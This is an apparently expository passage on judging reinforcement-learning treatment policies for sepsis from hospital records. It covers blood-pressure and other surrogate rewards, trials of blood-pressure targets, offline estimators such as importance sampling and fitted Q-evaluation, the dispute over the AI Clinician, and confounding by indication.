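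The reduced cardiac output suggests how MAP could improve while patients did worse. MAP is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels. If output falls from 6 to 4.5 litres a minute while resistance rises from 10 to 17 units, MAP rises from 60 to about 77, which is in range, but the organs receive a quarter less blood. The trial cannot establish that reduced blood flow caused the deaths, but the adverse events are consistent with that explanation.

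None of this proves that norepinephrine does the same. It stimulates the heart as well as tightening the blood vessels, and SCCM recommends it as the first-line vasopressor. Two drugs can have the same pressure range but very different values of c, the effect by other routes.

### Other readings that treatment can correct

*What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* (Singer and Vincent, 2026) summarizes trials of hetastarch, a fluid whose large starch molecules help hold water in the blood vessels. Critically ill patients needed less fluid with hetastarch than with salt solutions but had a higher risk of death and of needing renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis. In surgical patients, a similar meta-analysis found less need for vasopressors, shorter hospital stays, and no effect on kidney function or mortality. A reward that penalized fluid and vasopressor use would have favoured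 hetastarch in both groups. SCCM recommends against starches in sepsis, based on high-certainty evidence.

A policy's ventilator settings can depend heavily on which reading the designer chooses to reward. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs, large breaths clear more carbon dioxide and keep the blood less acidic, but they overstretch the lungs. SCCM recommends breaths of 6 mL per kilogram over breaths above 10 mL per kilogram, and an upper limit of 30 cm of water for plateau pressure, the pressure in the lungs when the ventilator pauses after a breath. Both recommendations rest on high-certainty evidence. Rewarding normal carbon dioxide would push a policy toward large breaths, whereas rewarding safe plateau pressure would push it toward small ones.

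Oxygen readings have a similar weakness. Clinicians can usually raise them by increasing the pressure that the ventilator maintains between breaths. Singer and Vincent tabulate four major trials of this approach. Mortality was lower with the higher pressure in two trials and higher in the other two. In the worst result, mortality was 55.3% with the higher pressure and 49.3% with the lower pressure.

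For several other readings, SCCM's 2026 guideline advises less correction than a simple safe-range reward would encourage:

| Abnormal reading | Treatment that could correct it | Advice in sepsis or septic shock | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Drugs or surface cooling | Suggests against, as a way to improve outcomes | Very low |
| Fast heart rate | Beta-blockers | Suggests against, as a treatment for septic shock | Very low |
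| Acidic blood from poor circulation | Sodium bicarbonate | Suggests against, as a way to improve circulation or reduce vasopressors | Low |
| The same, with pH 7.2 or below and kidney injury | Sodium bicarbonate | Suggests using it | Very low |
| High glucose | Insulin | Recommends starting at 180 mg/dL | Moderate |
| Low oxygen | More inspired oxygen | Accepts a lower or a higher target | Low |

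Where the certainty is low or very low, the evidence does not firmly establish harm, but it also gives little reason to assume that a normal reading will help. The insulin threshold is far above a normal fasting glucose of about 100 mg/dL, so a reward based on the normal laboratory range would penalize glucose levels that the guideline leaves untreated. For oxygen, most trials behind the advice compared a saturation of about 90–93% with one of at least 96%. SCCM notes that fingertip sensors are less accurate in patients with shock or darker skin, so the saturation reading itself may be misleading.

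### Trials of blood pressure targets

A MAP target is a simple treatment policy of giving enough vasopressor to keep the pressure within a set range. Trials of such targets are therefore the most direct test of a safe-range reward for blood pressure.

*High versus low blood-pressure target in patients with septic shock* (Asfar, Meziani and colleagues, 2014) reports SEPSISPAM, a French trial that assigned 776 patients to a mean arterial pressure target of either 80–85 or 65–70 mm Hg. After 28 days, 36.6% of the high-target group and 34.0% of the low-target group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. New atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was more common with the high target. Among patients with chronic high blood pressure, fewer needed renal replacement therapy with the high target, but the trial found no difference in deaths among them.

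The 65 trial compared a lower target of 60–65 with usual care in 2,600 British patients aged 65 or over, about half of whom had septic shock. The lower target cut the median total vasopressor dose from 26.4 to 17.7 mg. Mortality at 90 days was 2.85 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval, 6.75 lower to 1.05 higher). *Optimal target blood pressure in critically ill adult patients with vasodilatory shock* (Yoshimoto, Fukui and colleagues, 2022) pooled three trials with 3,357 patients and also found no significant difference in mortality between higher and lower targets (risk ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.16).

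A later Japanese trial, OPTPRESS, had a much worse result for high targets. *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) compared SEPSISPAM's two bands in patients aged 65 or over. The investigators planned to enrol 836 patients but stopped at 518 because an interim analysis suggested harm. Mortality was 10.7 percentage points higher with the high target (95% confidence interval, 2.6 to 18.9).

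| Trial | Higher target | Lower target | Deaths by day 90, higher target | Deaths by day 90, lower target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM | 80–85 | 65–70 | 43.8% | 42.3% |
| 65 trial | Usual care | 60–65 | 43.8% | 41.0% |
| OPTPRESS | 80–85 | 65–70 | 39.3% | 28.6% |

OPTPRESS may overstate the difference between the two targets, as trials that stop early for an unexpectedly large difference tend to do. More patients in the low-target group had no other chronic illness (24.3% against 16.3%), although adjusting for differences between the groups gave similar results. Staff also knew which target each patient had. But the three trials found no sign that a higher target saves lives, and OPTPRESS found none even in patients with known chronic hypertension, whom doctors had most expected to benefit.

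Suppose a safe-range reward gives 1 point at each step when MAP is between 65 and 90, and readings under each OPTPRESS target follow a bell curve around the middle of the target band, with a standard deviation of 8. The high target would then have 81% of readings in range, compared with 62% for the low target, where many readings dip just below 65. Over 18 steps, the high target would earn 14.6 points and the low target 11.2. The real gap would probably be smaller, since pressures in the low-target group often ran above their band. Still, the reward favors policies that keep MAP near the middle of a wide safe range, well above the pressure that the guideline recommends, and give the extra vasopressor needed to do so.

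Patients in OPTPRESS received considerably more norepinephrine with the high target, a median of 15.6 mg over 72 hours compared with 9.6 mg with the low one, and stayed on vasopressors for a median of 65 hours rather than 42. *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025), a reanalysis of SEPSISPAM, tried to separate the ways the high target might cause harm. It estimated that the high target raised mortality by 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.2 to 4.7) through high norepinephrine doses, and by another 1.2 points through mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation, that had not cleared after a day. With these and other 24-hour measurements held at the levels expected under the low target, the remaining effect was close to zero, though with a wide confidence interval.

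This fits the idea that the drug does harm by a route other than blood pressure, but it is weaker evidence than the trial itself because SEPSISPAM randomized the target, not the dose each patient needed, and patients who need high doses are sicker. The same reanalysis found no sign that patients' characteristics at the start predicted who would benefit from a higher target. This suggests that personalizing the target may not help much, although 776 patients are few for detecting such differences.

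### Did the trials really test the targets?

Singer and Vincent think the blood pressure trials cannot support firm conclusions. They say that no trial came close to its target pressures, and that only SEPSISPAM achieved a clear difference in pressure between its groups. They blame the design, which left busy bedside staff to adjust the drugs. They also suspect that using a single target regardless of age or hypertension helps some patients and harms others, and that the average result hides this.

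Overlap between the groups would shrink any difference, so it could hide a benefit in SEPSISPAM or the 65 trial. It does not readily explain the 10.7 percentage points of excess mortality in OPTPRESS. Singer and Vincent suggest that too much vasopressor, especially vasopressin, may explain that result, which concedes that reaching the target can do more harm than good. Imperfect adherence also has to be counted when predicting what happens if a hospital adopts a target, and bedside staff may not fully follow a computer policy's dose recommendations either.

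Endo and colleagues explain the missed targets differently. Many patients in the low-target group had blood pressure above their target range because they had recovered and no longer needed vasopressors. Some of the sickest patients never reached their target range, even on high doses. The team argues that because of this gap between intended and observed pressure, only randomized trials can examine the question properly. In ordinary records, recovering patients would have high readings and dying patients would have low ones, and an analyst could mistake this pattern for the effect of the pressure.

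A later analysis of the same patients illustrates the problem. In *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, Yokoyama, Hayasaka and colleagues (2026) examined how long patients took to reach their target blood pressure. Those who took at least 12 hours, or never reached it, had about 1.5 times the odds of death of those who took an hour or less, according to an editorial on the analysis, *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026). But all 18 patients who never reached the target died, and without them the difference was no longer significant. The patients whose blood pressure recovered slowly may simply have had the worst shock.

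### The case for a lower limit

Blood pressure still matters. Wieruszewski and Jozwiak stress that critically low pressure starves tissues of blood and can lead to irreversible organ injury, circulatory collapse and death. They cite observational studies in which patients who spent more time below target had more kidney injury, heart injury and hospital deaths. Severity of illness probably explains some of this association, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because organs cannot survive without blood flow. None of the three trials assigned patients to a pressure below 60, so they do not show how low a target can safely be.

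The editorial also notes that OPTPRESS recorded MAP only every four hours and could miss changes in between. Most sepsis policies built from hospital records also use four-hour blocks. A patient with a MAP of 68 at every recording may have spent an hour at 50 in between, and a state and reward based only on those recordings would not reflect it.

The evidence for a floor of exactly 65 mm Hg is weaker than its prominence suggests. Rimawi (2026), in *Rewriting the Resuscitation End Points*, traces it largely to consensus and observational associations. SCCM still keeps the floor, but adds that clinicians should use a reasonable range, such as 5 mm Hg either side, because nobody can hold a pressure at exactly 65. That is a safe range, but much narrower than 65–90.

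Some care guided by measurements has also done better than the alternative. In the 2019 trial ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, as Rimawi describes it, clinicians guided treatment by either blood lactate or capillary refill time, the time colour takes to return to a fingertip after it is pressed. The refill group received less fluid and had less organ dysfunction at 72 hours. Organ dysfunction is closer than refill time to what patients care about, but it is still a surrogate for survival and recovery. SCCM suggests using refill time alongside other signs, based on low-certainty evidence.

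A more recent trial, TARTARE-2S, compared care guided by signs of tissue blood flow with standard care, with 97 patients in each group. Rimawi reports that the blood-flow group had lower blood pressures but spent about the same number of days alive with normal lactate and without drugs to support the circulation (a median of 23, against 22 with standard care). Thirty-day mortality was 24.7% in the blood-flow group and 27.8% in the standard-care group. Because the groups were small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 15 fewer deaths per hundred patients to 9 more. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about lower pressures but doesn't show that they are as safe as higher ones.

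### When a proxy deserves trust

A treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on survival, a property that *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls trial-level surrogacy. In all three trials of blood pressure targets between about 65 and 85, the higher target came with more deaths, though only OPTPRESS found a difference too large to put down to chance. A reward that increases with pressure in that range therefore has no support as a measure of benefit.

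At a MAP of 45, by contrast, b in the formula above is probably large, and a modest dose of norepinephrine may do far more good by raising the pressure than it does harm in other ways. As the pressure rises, b shrinks toward zero, but each further increase in dose still carries risks. A proxy that rewards higher pressure can therefore be right from 45 to 60 mm Hg but wrong from 60 to 75.

A vital sign also has to be validated separately for each treatment. A trial that validated MAP for norepinephrine would not have validated it for 546C88, and evidence from usual doses would not cover a policy that gave much higher ones. Policies learned from records often combine treatments in ways that no trial has tested. The AI Clinician would have used vasopressors much more than clinicians did, so its real benefit depends heavily on how these drugs affect patients other than through blood pressure.

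## How do offline estimators work, and how much data do they really use?

Even if the reward were exactly right, an analyst would have to estimate a policy's value from patients who mostly received other treatment. If survival is all that matters, scored as +100 for a survivor and −100 for a death, and the recorded state is complete, the only error left is the statistical error, V̂ − Vₛ. Importance sampling reweights the recorded patients, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) predicts their outcomes by regression, and model-based evaluation simulates new patients. Doubly robust estimators combine weights with predictions. All of them depend on overlap, meaning that clinicians sometimes gave similar patients the treatments the target policy would give.

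### Importance sampling

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the target policy gives treatment a in state s, and μ(a|s) for the probability that clinicians gave it. A patient with 18 steps gets the weight

w = [ π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁) ] × … × [ π(a₁₈|s₁₈) / μ(a₁₈|s₁₈) ]

The estimate is the average of the weighted returns over N patients, where R is a patient's total discounted reward:

V̂ = ( w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N ) / N

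If clinicians give a treatment to 20% of similar patients and the target policy would give it to 60%, each patient who received it gets a weight of 3, so that treated patients make up 60% of the weighted group. The weight doesn't include the probabilities of how the illness progresses after a given treatment, because they are the same under both policies and cancel.

The average is right in the long run if there is overlap, if the state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if the analyst estimates the clinicians' treatment probabilities correctly. Estimates are needed because nobody records those probabilities. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes two ways to make them: counting how often clinicians gave each treatment in each state, or training a classifier to predict their choice. Small errors in the estimates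 multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.50 at every step and the estimate is 0.55, the weight after 18 steps is less than a fifth of what it should be.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

V̂ = ( w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N ) / ( w₁ + … + w_N )

The weighted version is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the data grow, and its estimates vary much less than unweighted ones. When Gottesman and colleagues tried the unweighted versions on sepsis records, the estimates fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A weighted estimate always lies between the lowest and highest returns in the data, so it looks reasonable even when it depends on very few patients. If only one patient has a nonzero weight, the estimate equals that patient's return. Gottesman and colleagues therefore treat extreme unweighted estimates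 as a sign that the weighted ones may be unreliable too.

A per-decision version multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step when it arrives. This helps when rewards come throughout the stay but makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end.

### How many patients are left?

Many learned policies are deterministic: they name one treatment for each state. A patient's weight then drops to zero at the first step where the clinicians did something else. Suppose there are 5,000 patients and clinicians match the target policy with the same probability at each of 18 steps:

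| Chance of a match at each step | Patients who match at all 18 steps | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,986 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 750 | 6.7 |
| 0.80 | 90 | 56 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 262,144 |

When agreement is 0.80, which most people would call good, the evaluation uses about 90 patients. If 18% of them die, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate is about 10% to 26%. When agreement is 0.50, a hospital would need records of about 262,000 patients to expect one match.

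The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. A common formula is

ESS = ( sum of the weights )² / ( sum of the squared weights )

Ninety patients with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 90, but four patients with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an ESS of 1.6. Gottesman and colleagues define ESS more simply, as the number of patients with nonzero weights. The two definitions agree when all the nonzero weights are equal.

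Of 3,855 sepsis patients in the test data, an average of 25 had nonzero weight under the learned policy. Even the deterministic policy closest to ordinary practice, which always gives the treatment that clinicians most often chose in that state, matched only 167 patients throughout. Patients who matched the learned policy also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 in the whole cohort, because a short stay offers fewer chances for clinicians to depart from the policy. An evaluation based on these patients provides little evidence about those who spend three days in intensive care.

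Analysts often soften a deterministic policy, as the AI Clinician's team did, so that it gives the recommended treatment with probability 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. Every patient then has a nonzero weight, but most weights are tiny. With 25 treatments and ε = 0.01, a patient's weight is divided by 240 at each step where the clinicians gave a treatment that the policy didn't recommend and that they chose 10% of the time. In the example with 80% agreement, the effective sample size rises only from 90 to about 93. Raising ε to 0.1 brings it to about 125, which makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is then for a different policy, one that follows the original through all 18 steps in just 15% of patients.

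### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) can use data from patients whose treatment sometimes departed from the target policy. It estimates the Q-function, which *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expected cumulative reward from a given state and first action when the policy chooses every later action. The analyst estimates this function backwards, from the last decision to the first.

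At the last step, a regression predicts the final reward from the state and the treatment:

Q₁₈(s, a) = predicted r₁₈

At each earlier step t, a new regression predicts the reward at that step plus the value of the state s′ that follows, if the target policy takes over there:

Qₜ(s, a) = predicted [ rₜ + γ × sum over a′ of π(a′|s′) Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

After the regression for step 1, the estimator computes Q₁ for each patient's first state and the treatment the target policy would give there, then averages these values to get the estimate.

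Suppose a patient receives norepinephrine at step 17 and a litre of fluid at step 18, then dies. The target policy would have given no fluid at step 18, and similar patients who received none usually survived, with a predicted return of +60. FQE uses that +60, discounted once, as the result of the norepinephrine at step 17, even though this patient died. This is correct if the other patients were similar. Combining the first half of one patient's stay with the second half of another's in this way lets the analyst use far more of the data than importance sampling does.

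FQE is accurate only if the state is complete, there is overlap at each step, and the regression is flexible enough to fit the true Q-function without fitting noise. If clinicians rarely gave a treatment in some state, the regression still estimates its value by extrapolating from other treatments or other patients. Errors also accumulate, because each regression uses the predictions of the one before. An overestimate of 1.7 points at each of 18 steps adds up to about 28 points when γ is 0.99, which is as large as the gap between the clinicians' 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5.

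### Model-based evaluation

The analyst can instead estimate how patients move between states and then simulate the target policy. With discrete states, counting is enough:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of moves from s to s′ after a) / (number of times clinicians gave a in s)

The value is the average return of the simulated patients. This estimate is accurate if the model is accurate for the treatments the target policy would choose, including those clinicians seldom gave. Estimates from a model vary less than reweighted ones but can be consistently wrong. In the sepsis experiment of Gottesman and colleagues, where γ was 0.95, the clinicians' policy was worth about 30. With the average stay of 13 steps, a value of 50 would mean that nobody died. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall to about seven steps.

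In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues report checking the AI Clinician's model by simulating 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. However, a model built by counting reproduces the overall death rate of its own data almost automatically when it simulates the policy behind those data, whether or not its states are complete. The check also does not test the model's predictions under different treatment.

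### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a prediction and uses the weighted patients to correct it. For a single decision, each patient contributes

V̂(s) + [ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ] × [ r − Q̂(s, a) ]

Q̂ is the predicted reward for the treatment the patient received, and V̂(s) is the predicted reward under the target policy. Provided there is overlap, the estimate is right in the long run if either the predictions or the weights are right. When the predictions are right, the errors r − Q̂ average zero, so the correction does too, whatever the weights are. If only the weights are right, the correction removes the error in the predictions. For a longer stay, the analyst applies the same formula from the last step backwards, replacing r with the reward at that step plus the discounted estimate for the rest of the stay.

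In practice both parts are usually somewhat wrong, and a correction based on 25 patients cannot remove much of the model's error. Gottesman and colleagues found that the learned policy scored higher than the clinicians' under a weighted doubly robust estimator, and that the estimates varied fairly little across random splits of the data. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, the estimates varied more and the advantage disappeared. They attribute the first result to optimistic bias carried over from the model.

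Researchers keep proposing ways to reduce the variance further. For example, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) subtracts an average of earlier value predictions from the current one. On hospital records, though, nobody knows the true value, so lower variance is not evidence that an estimate is closer to it.

### When clinicians never gave the treatment

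An invented example shows what each method does without overlap. Of 1,000 patients, 600 are mildly ill and 400 severely ill. Clinicians leave half of the mildly ill untreated, and 5% of the mildly ill die either way. They treat every severely ill patient, and 40% of these die. Without treatment, 70% would die, but the records contain no such patient. The clinicians' policy is worth 62 points, and a policy of never treating anyone is worth 38. The estimates for never treating are:

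| Method | Estimate | Treatment of the 400 severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 54 | Counts each as a reward of zero |
| Weighted importance sampling | 90 | Leaves them out |
| Regression or model with one treatment effect for everyone | 62 | Predicts that 40% die, as with treatment |
| Doubly robust, with the same regression | 62 | The same, with no correction |
| Truth | 38 | 70% die |

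Every method overestimates the policy's value, and weighted importance sampling ranks it far above the clinicians' treatment. The first row depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, give the general formula for the bias. The estimate omits the expected reward of every treatment that clinicians never gave, multiplied by how often the target policy would give it. With rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the same omission lowers the estimated survival for never treating to 57%, when the true figure is 69%.

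The regression fits all the available data perfectly, but it fails because the records allow a comparison only among the mildly ill, for whom treatment makes no difference. The doubly robust estimate also fails, because every severely ill patient has a weight of zero, so their outcomes cannot reveal the error.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Gottesman and colleagues found the same ranking in real sepsis records. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the learned policy, random treatment and the clinicians' own decisions. The estimate was based on patients who received neither treatment, and those patients were at low risk.

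Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to the same pattern in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 models its developers built, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. They argue that the evaluation favours policies that avoid difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite aggressive treatment, the death lowers the clinicians' estimated value. It hardly changes the estimate for a policy that would have done something else, because the patient's weight is close to zero. With good overlap and enough data, a few sick patients who did receive the other treatment would get large weights and offset this effect, but a small sample may contain no such patients.

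Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, using one-hour steps. Mortality in this group was 40%, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, or roughly 30% mortality. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during much of a 15-hour period when the patient's mean arterial pressure was often below 65.

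Komorowski and colleagues answered that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients, so it cannot fairly be compared with the other two. They argued that the AI policy does not have this problem, because it gives more vasopressor than clinicians do and so could not have gained from selecting untreated patients. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had studied far fewer patients with a different model, and that one patient's chart proves nothing about the original system. As evidence of overlap, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action.

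The objection to the reconstruction is fair, because leaving out patients who never needed a vasopressor removes the decision of when to start one, and the reconstructed policy may make mistakes that the AI Clinician doesn't. But the reply concedes that the estimator can rank a policy too high when the matching patients are unrepresentative, and it gives no evidence that the patients who matched the AI policy were typical. The 5% figure doesn't establish enough overlap either. It may be adequate for judging one decision, but over 14 steps, about the length of an average stay in the AI Clinician's data, a 5% chance of agreement at each step would leave fewer than one match in a billion billion patients.

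Komorowski and colleagues had also reported that mortality was lowest when the clinicians' doses matched the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues tested this kind of argument by plotting mortality against the difference between actual and recommended dose. The curve for their learned policy was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths at zero difference. The curves for a random policy and for never treating were also U-shaped, and with vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most recommended doses are small compared with the largest ones that clinicians gave, so a large difference mainly identifies a very sick patient. The reply acknowledges another weakness of the AI Clinician's version, which averaged the difference over the stay, so a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as having received the recommended treatment.

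### Confidence lower bounds

A cautious developer might adopt a policy only if its value is very probably above that of current practice. A 95% lower bound is a number calculated so that, in 95% of repeated samples, it lies below the true value. A classic inequality, due to Hoeffding, gives one without assuming anything about the shape of the data except its range. If a reward of 1 means survival and 0 means death, and w_max is the largest possible weight, then

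lower bound = estimate − w_max × √( ln 20 / 2N )

With 5,000 patients, the square root is 0.0173. If clinicians match the policy 95% of the time at each step, w_max is 2.5 and the margin is about 4 percentage points of survival. At 90% the margin is 12 points, and at 80% it is 96 points. An estimated survival of 82% would then have a lower bound of −14%, which is uninformative because survival can't be negative. Reducing the margin to 5 points at 80% agreement would take about 1.8 million patients. Bounds that also use the observed variance can be much tighter, but no calculation can make up for having too few patients.

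The bootstrap usually gives narrower intervals. The analyst repeatedly resamples the patients at random, with replacement, recalculates the estimate for each sample, and takes a low percentile of these estimates as the bound. Komorowski and colleagues used it with weighted importance sampling. They acknowledge that the interval may be biased because the estimator is, but cite work describing bootstrapping as safe enough for healthcare and accurate with less data than exact methods need.

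A bootstrap lower bound is doubtful when only a few patients have any weight. Suppose 25 patients match and all survive. The bootstrap only resamples observed patients, so every sample containing any of these 25 gives 100% survival, and the lower bound is 100%. An exact calculation from 25 survivors out of 25 gives a lower bound of 89%, and even that holds only if those patients are typical.

Choosing among many policies adds to the error, because the highest estimate is usually high partly by luck. If 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest estimate would be about 24 points too high. The AI Clinician's team tested its chosen policy on a second database, which guards against this problem unless the patients there also rarely received the recommended treatments.

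### Which estimators rank policies correctly?

Researchers cannot check an estimate against a policy's true value using hospital records, so Tang and Wiens (2021) used the sepsis simulator described earlier, where they could calculate that value. They trained 96 policies with different neural-network settings and estimated the value of each from 10,000 simulated patients, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. They calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values, which is 1 if both put the policies in the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and averaged it over ten repetitions.

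| Estimator | Rank correlation | Behaviour of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Closest to the true values |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | Spread over almost the whole range from −1 to +1 |
| Model-based | 0.66 | Close to 0 for nearly all policies |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | Sometimes chose a policy more than 0.5 worse than the best |

The doubly robust estimator did worse than either of the two estimators it combines, despite its theoretical advantage. Tang and Wiens suggest several reasons, including limited data, random outcomes and errors in the estimated behaviour policy. The learning algorithm's own values for its policies were the poorest guide, with a correlation below 0.3. For all four estimators, the top five policies usually included one that was close to the best.

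FQE needs a new series of regressions for every policy, so it is slow. The paper proposes using weighted importance sampling to narrow the 96 policies to 24, then applying FQE to those. The selected policies were about as good as those selected with FQE alone, or slightly better, except when there were only about 500 patients.

These results favour FQE, but the simulated data made the test easier. Treatment was random, so every treatment appeared often in every kind of patient. There were only eight treatments, and the data contained each patient's full condition without error or gaps. Selection was slightly worse in a further test where simulated clinicians nearly always chose the best treatment. A good ranking also does not require accurate values. The model-based estimates ranked the policies fairly well but were too low almost everywhere, so they could help to choose between two new policies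 but could not show that either was better than current care.

### Staying close to current practice

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that clinicians used and policies that resemble what clinicians already do. They argue that records can help identify which existing decisions were best but cannot reveal an excellent treatment that nobody tried.

Small changes preserve much more of the data. Suppose clinicians give a certain treatment 20% of the time, and a new policy raises this to 30% at every step, reducing the alternatives in proportion. The effective sample size over 18 steps is about 1,680 of 5,000 patients. Changing a single decision also preserves more data. If the policy sets only the first dose, and 20% of patients already received that dose, 1,000 patients remain. However, smaller changes limit the possible gain, which makes it harder to detect.

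Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, reduce the usual 25 treatments to nine so that the records cover each one better. They base their recommendations on a score that combines each treatment's estimated value with the probability that clinicians would choose it. The score falls when models trained on different samples disagree. The clinician sets how much weight the estimated value receives.

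Their policy makes a decision every hour, however, so even 95% agreement at each step would leave only 2.5% of patients matching it throughout 72 hours. The models were also less certain about deteriorating patients, because such states are uncommon in the data. For patients near death, the learned policies recommended vasopressors far more often than clinicians gave them. A policy kept close to practice would mostly follow the clinicians in those states, where better advice could matter most.

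### Asking clinicians about the treatments nobody gave

Another way to address poor overlap is to collect more information. Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking clinicians what would probably have happened to a recorded patient under a different treatment, and adding their answers to the data.

Simply entering each answer as a new patient biases the estimate. For example, if one patient has a reward of 1 under either treatment and another has a reward of 0 under either treatment, every policy is worth 0.5. Suppose a clinician correctly judges that the first patient would also have scored 1 under the treatment they didn't receive. If the analyst adds this judgment as a third record, the first kind of patient appears twice as common as the second, and the estimated value of a new policy rises to 2/3.

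The solution is to divide each patient's single unit of weight between the real outcome and the judged ones. If a clinician has judged every alternative and the weights are equal, a patient with one decision contributes

π(a|s) × r + sum over the other treatments a′ of π(a′|s) × g(a′)

where r is the observed reward and g(a′) is the clinician's judgement for treatment a′. The estimate is right if the judgements are right on average, even for treatments that no patient received.

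The paper tests this in the sepsis simulator, with 1,000 patients in each of 50 datasets and simulated clinicians whose decisions were close to optimal:

| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling alone | 0.113 | 0.60 | 77 |
| Judgements added as new patients | 0.128 | 0.09 | 207 |
| Weight divided, perfect judgements | 0.013 | 0.995 | 994 |
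| Weight divided, judgements that assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 0.96 | 994 |
| The same, after a statistical correction | 0.028 | 0.98 | 994 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to hospitals. When treatment involves several steps, a perfect judgement has to predict what would happen if the target policy made every later decision, which a clinician can hardly know. Predicting the outcome under usual care is more realistic. The effective sample size is 994 in all three cases, although the typical error is more than five times as large in the second as in the first. Effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread, so it does not show when the judgements are wrong.

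The judgements in these experiments came from the simulator's true values, so the results show what good judgements could add, but not whether clinicians can supply them. Judging every alternative would also take 2.16 million judgements for 5,000 patients with 25 possible treatments at each of 18 steps. Tang and Wiens suggest collecting a smaller number and training a model on them to fill in the rest, which reduces the variance but can add bias.

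In the earlier example of mildly and severely ill patients, a clinician who estimated that 70% of the severely ill would die untreated would correct the value of never treating to 38. An estimate of 90% would change it to 22. Clinicians can probably foresee that withholding all treatment would be disastrous for patients in severe shock. Their judgement is less reliable when the best dose is disputed, as with blood pressure targets for patients with chronic hypertension.

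## What goes wrong when the record does not show the patient's full condition?

An evaluation can be wrong even when it includes plenty of patients who received the right treatments. All the estimators treat two patients in the same recorded state as interchangeable. If doctors knew something about those patients that the database lacks, the estimate converges to Vₛ, the value calculated as if the recorded state were complete, instead of the policy's true value V. Adding more patients does not help. In slides for a talk on their work, Oberst and Sontag name confounding, small samples and poorly specified rewards as reasons offline evaluation can fail. These correspond roughly to the errors Vₛ − V, V̂ − Vₛ and V − B, respectively.

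### Sicker patients receive more treatment

Doctors give vasopressors to patients they expect to deteriorate. Some of the signs that worry them, such as mottled skin or new confusion, may be missing from the extracted data. Patients on the drug then die more often than other patients in the same recorded state, even if the drug helps them. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome.

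In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same recorded state, half have a severe form of shock that doctors recognize at the bedside but the database does not show. A drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in these patients and from 10% to 8% in the others. Doctors give it to 80% of the patients with severe shock and 20% of the others. Of the 500 treated patients, 168 die, compared with 90 of the 500 untreated patients.

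| Policy | Estimated deaths | True deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| Current practice | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Treat everybody | 33.6% | 24.0% |

The estimates rank the three policies in the reverse of their true order. Importance sampling, FQE, a model built from counts and a doubly robust estimator all give these figures, because they all rely on a recorded state that is the same for every patient. The usual warning signs are also missing. Half the patients received each treatment, so overlap looks excellent, and the effective sample size is 500 for each of the new policies. Records of a million such patients would give the same percentages with a narrower confidence interval. If the data included the doctors' judgment of severity, the analyst could compare treated and untreated patients within each severity group and would get the correct figures.

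Missing information can bias an evaluation in favor of a treatment as well as against it. When a dying patient on a vasopressor chooses comfort care, doctors stop the drug and the patient dies soon afterwards. If the database doesn't record that choice, stopping the drug seems to have caused the death, which makes the vasopressor look more beneficial than it is.

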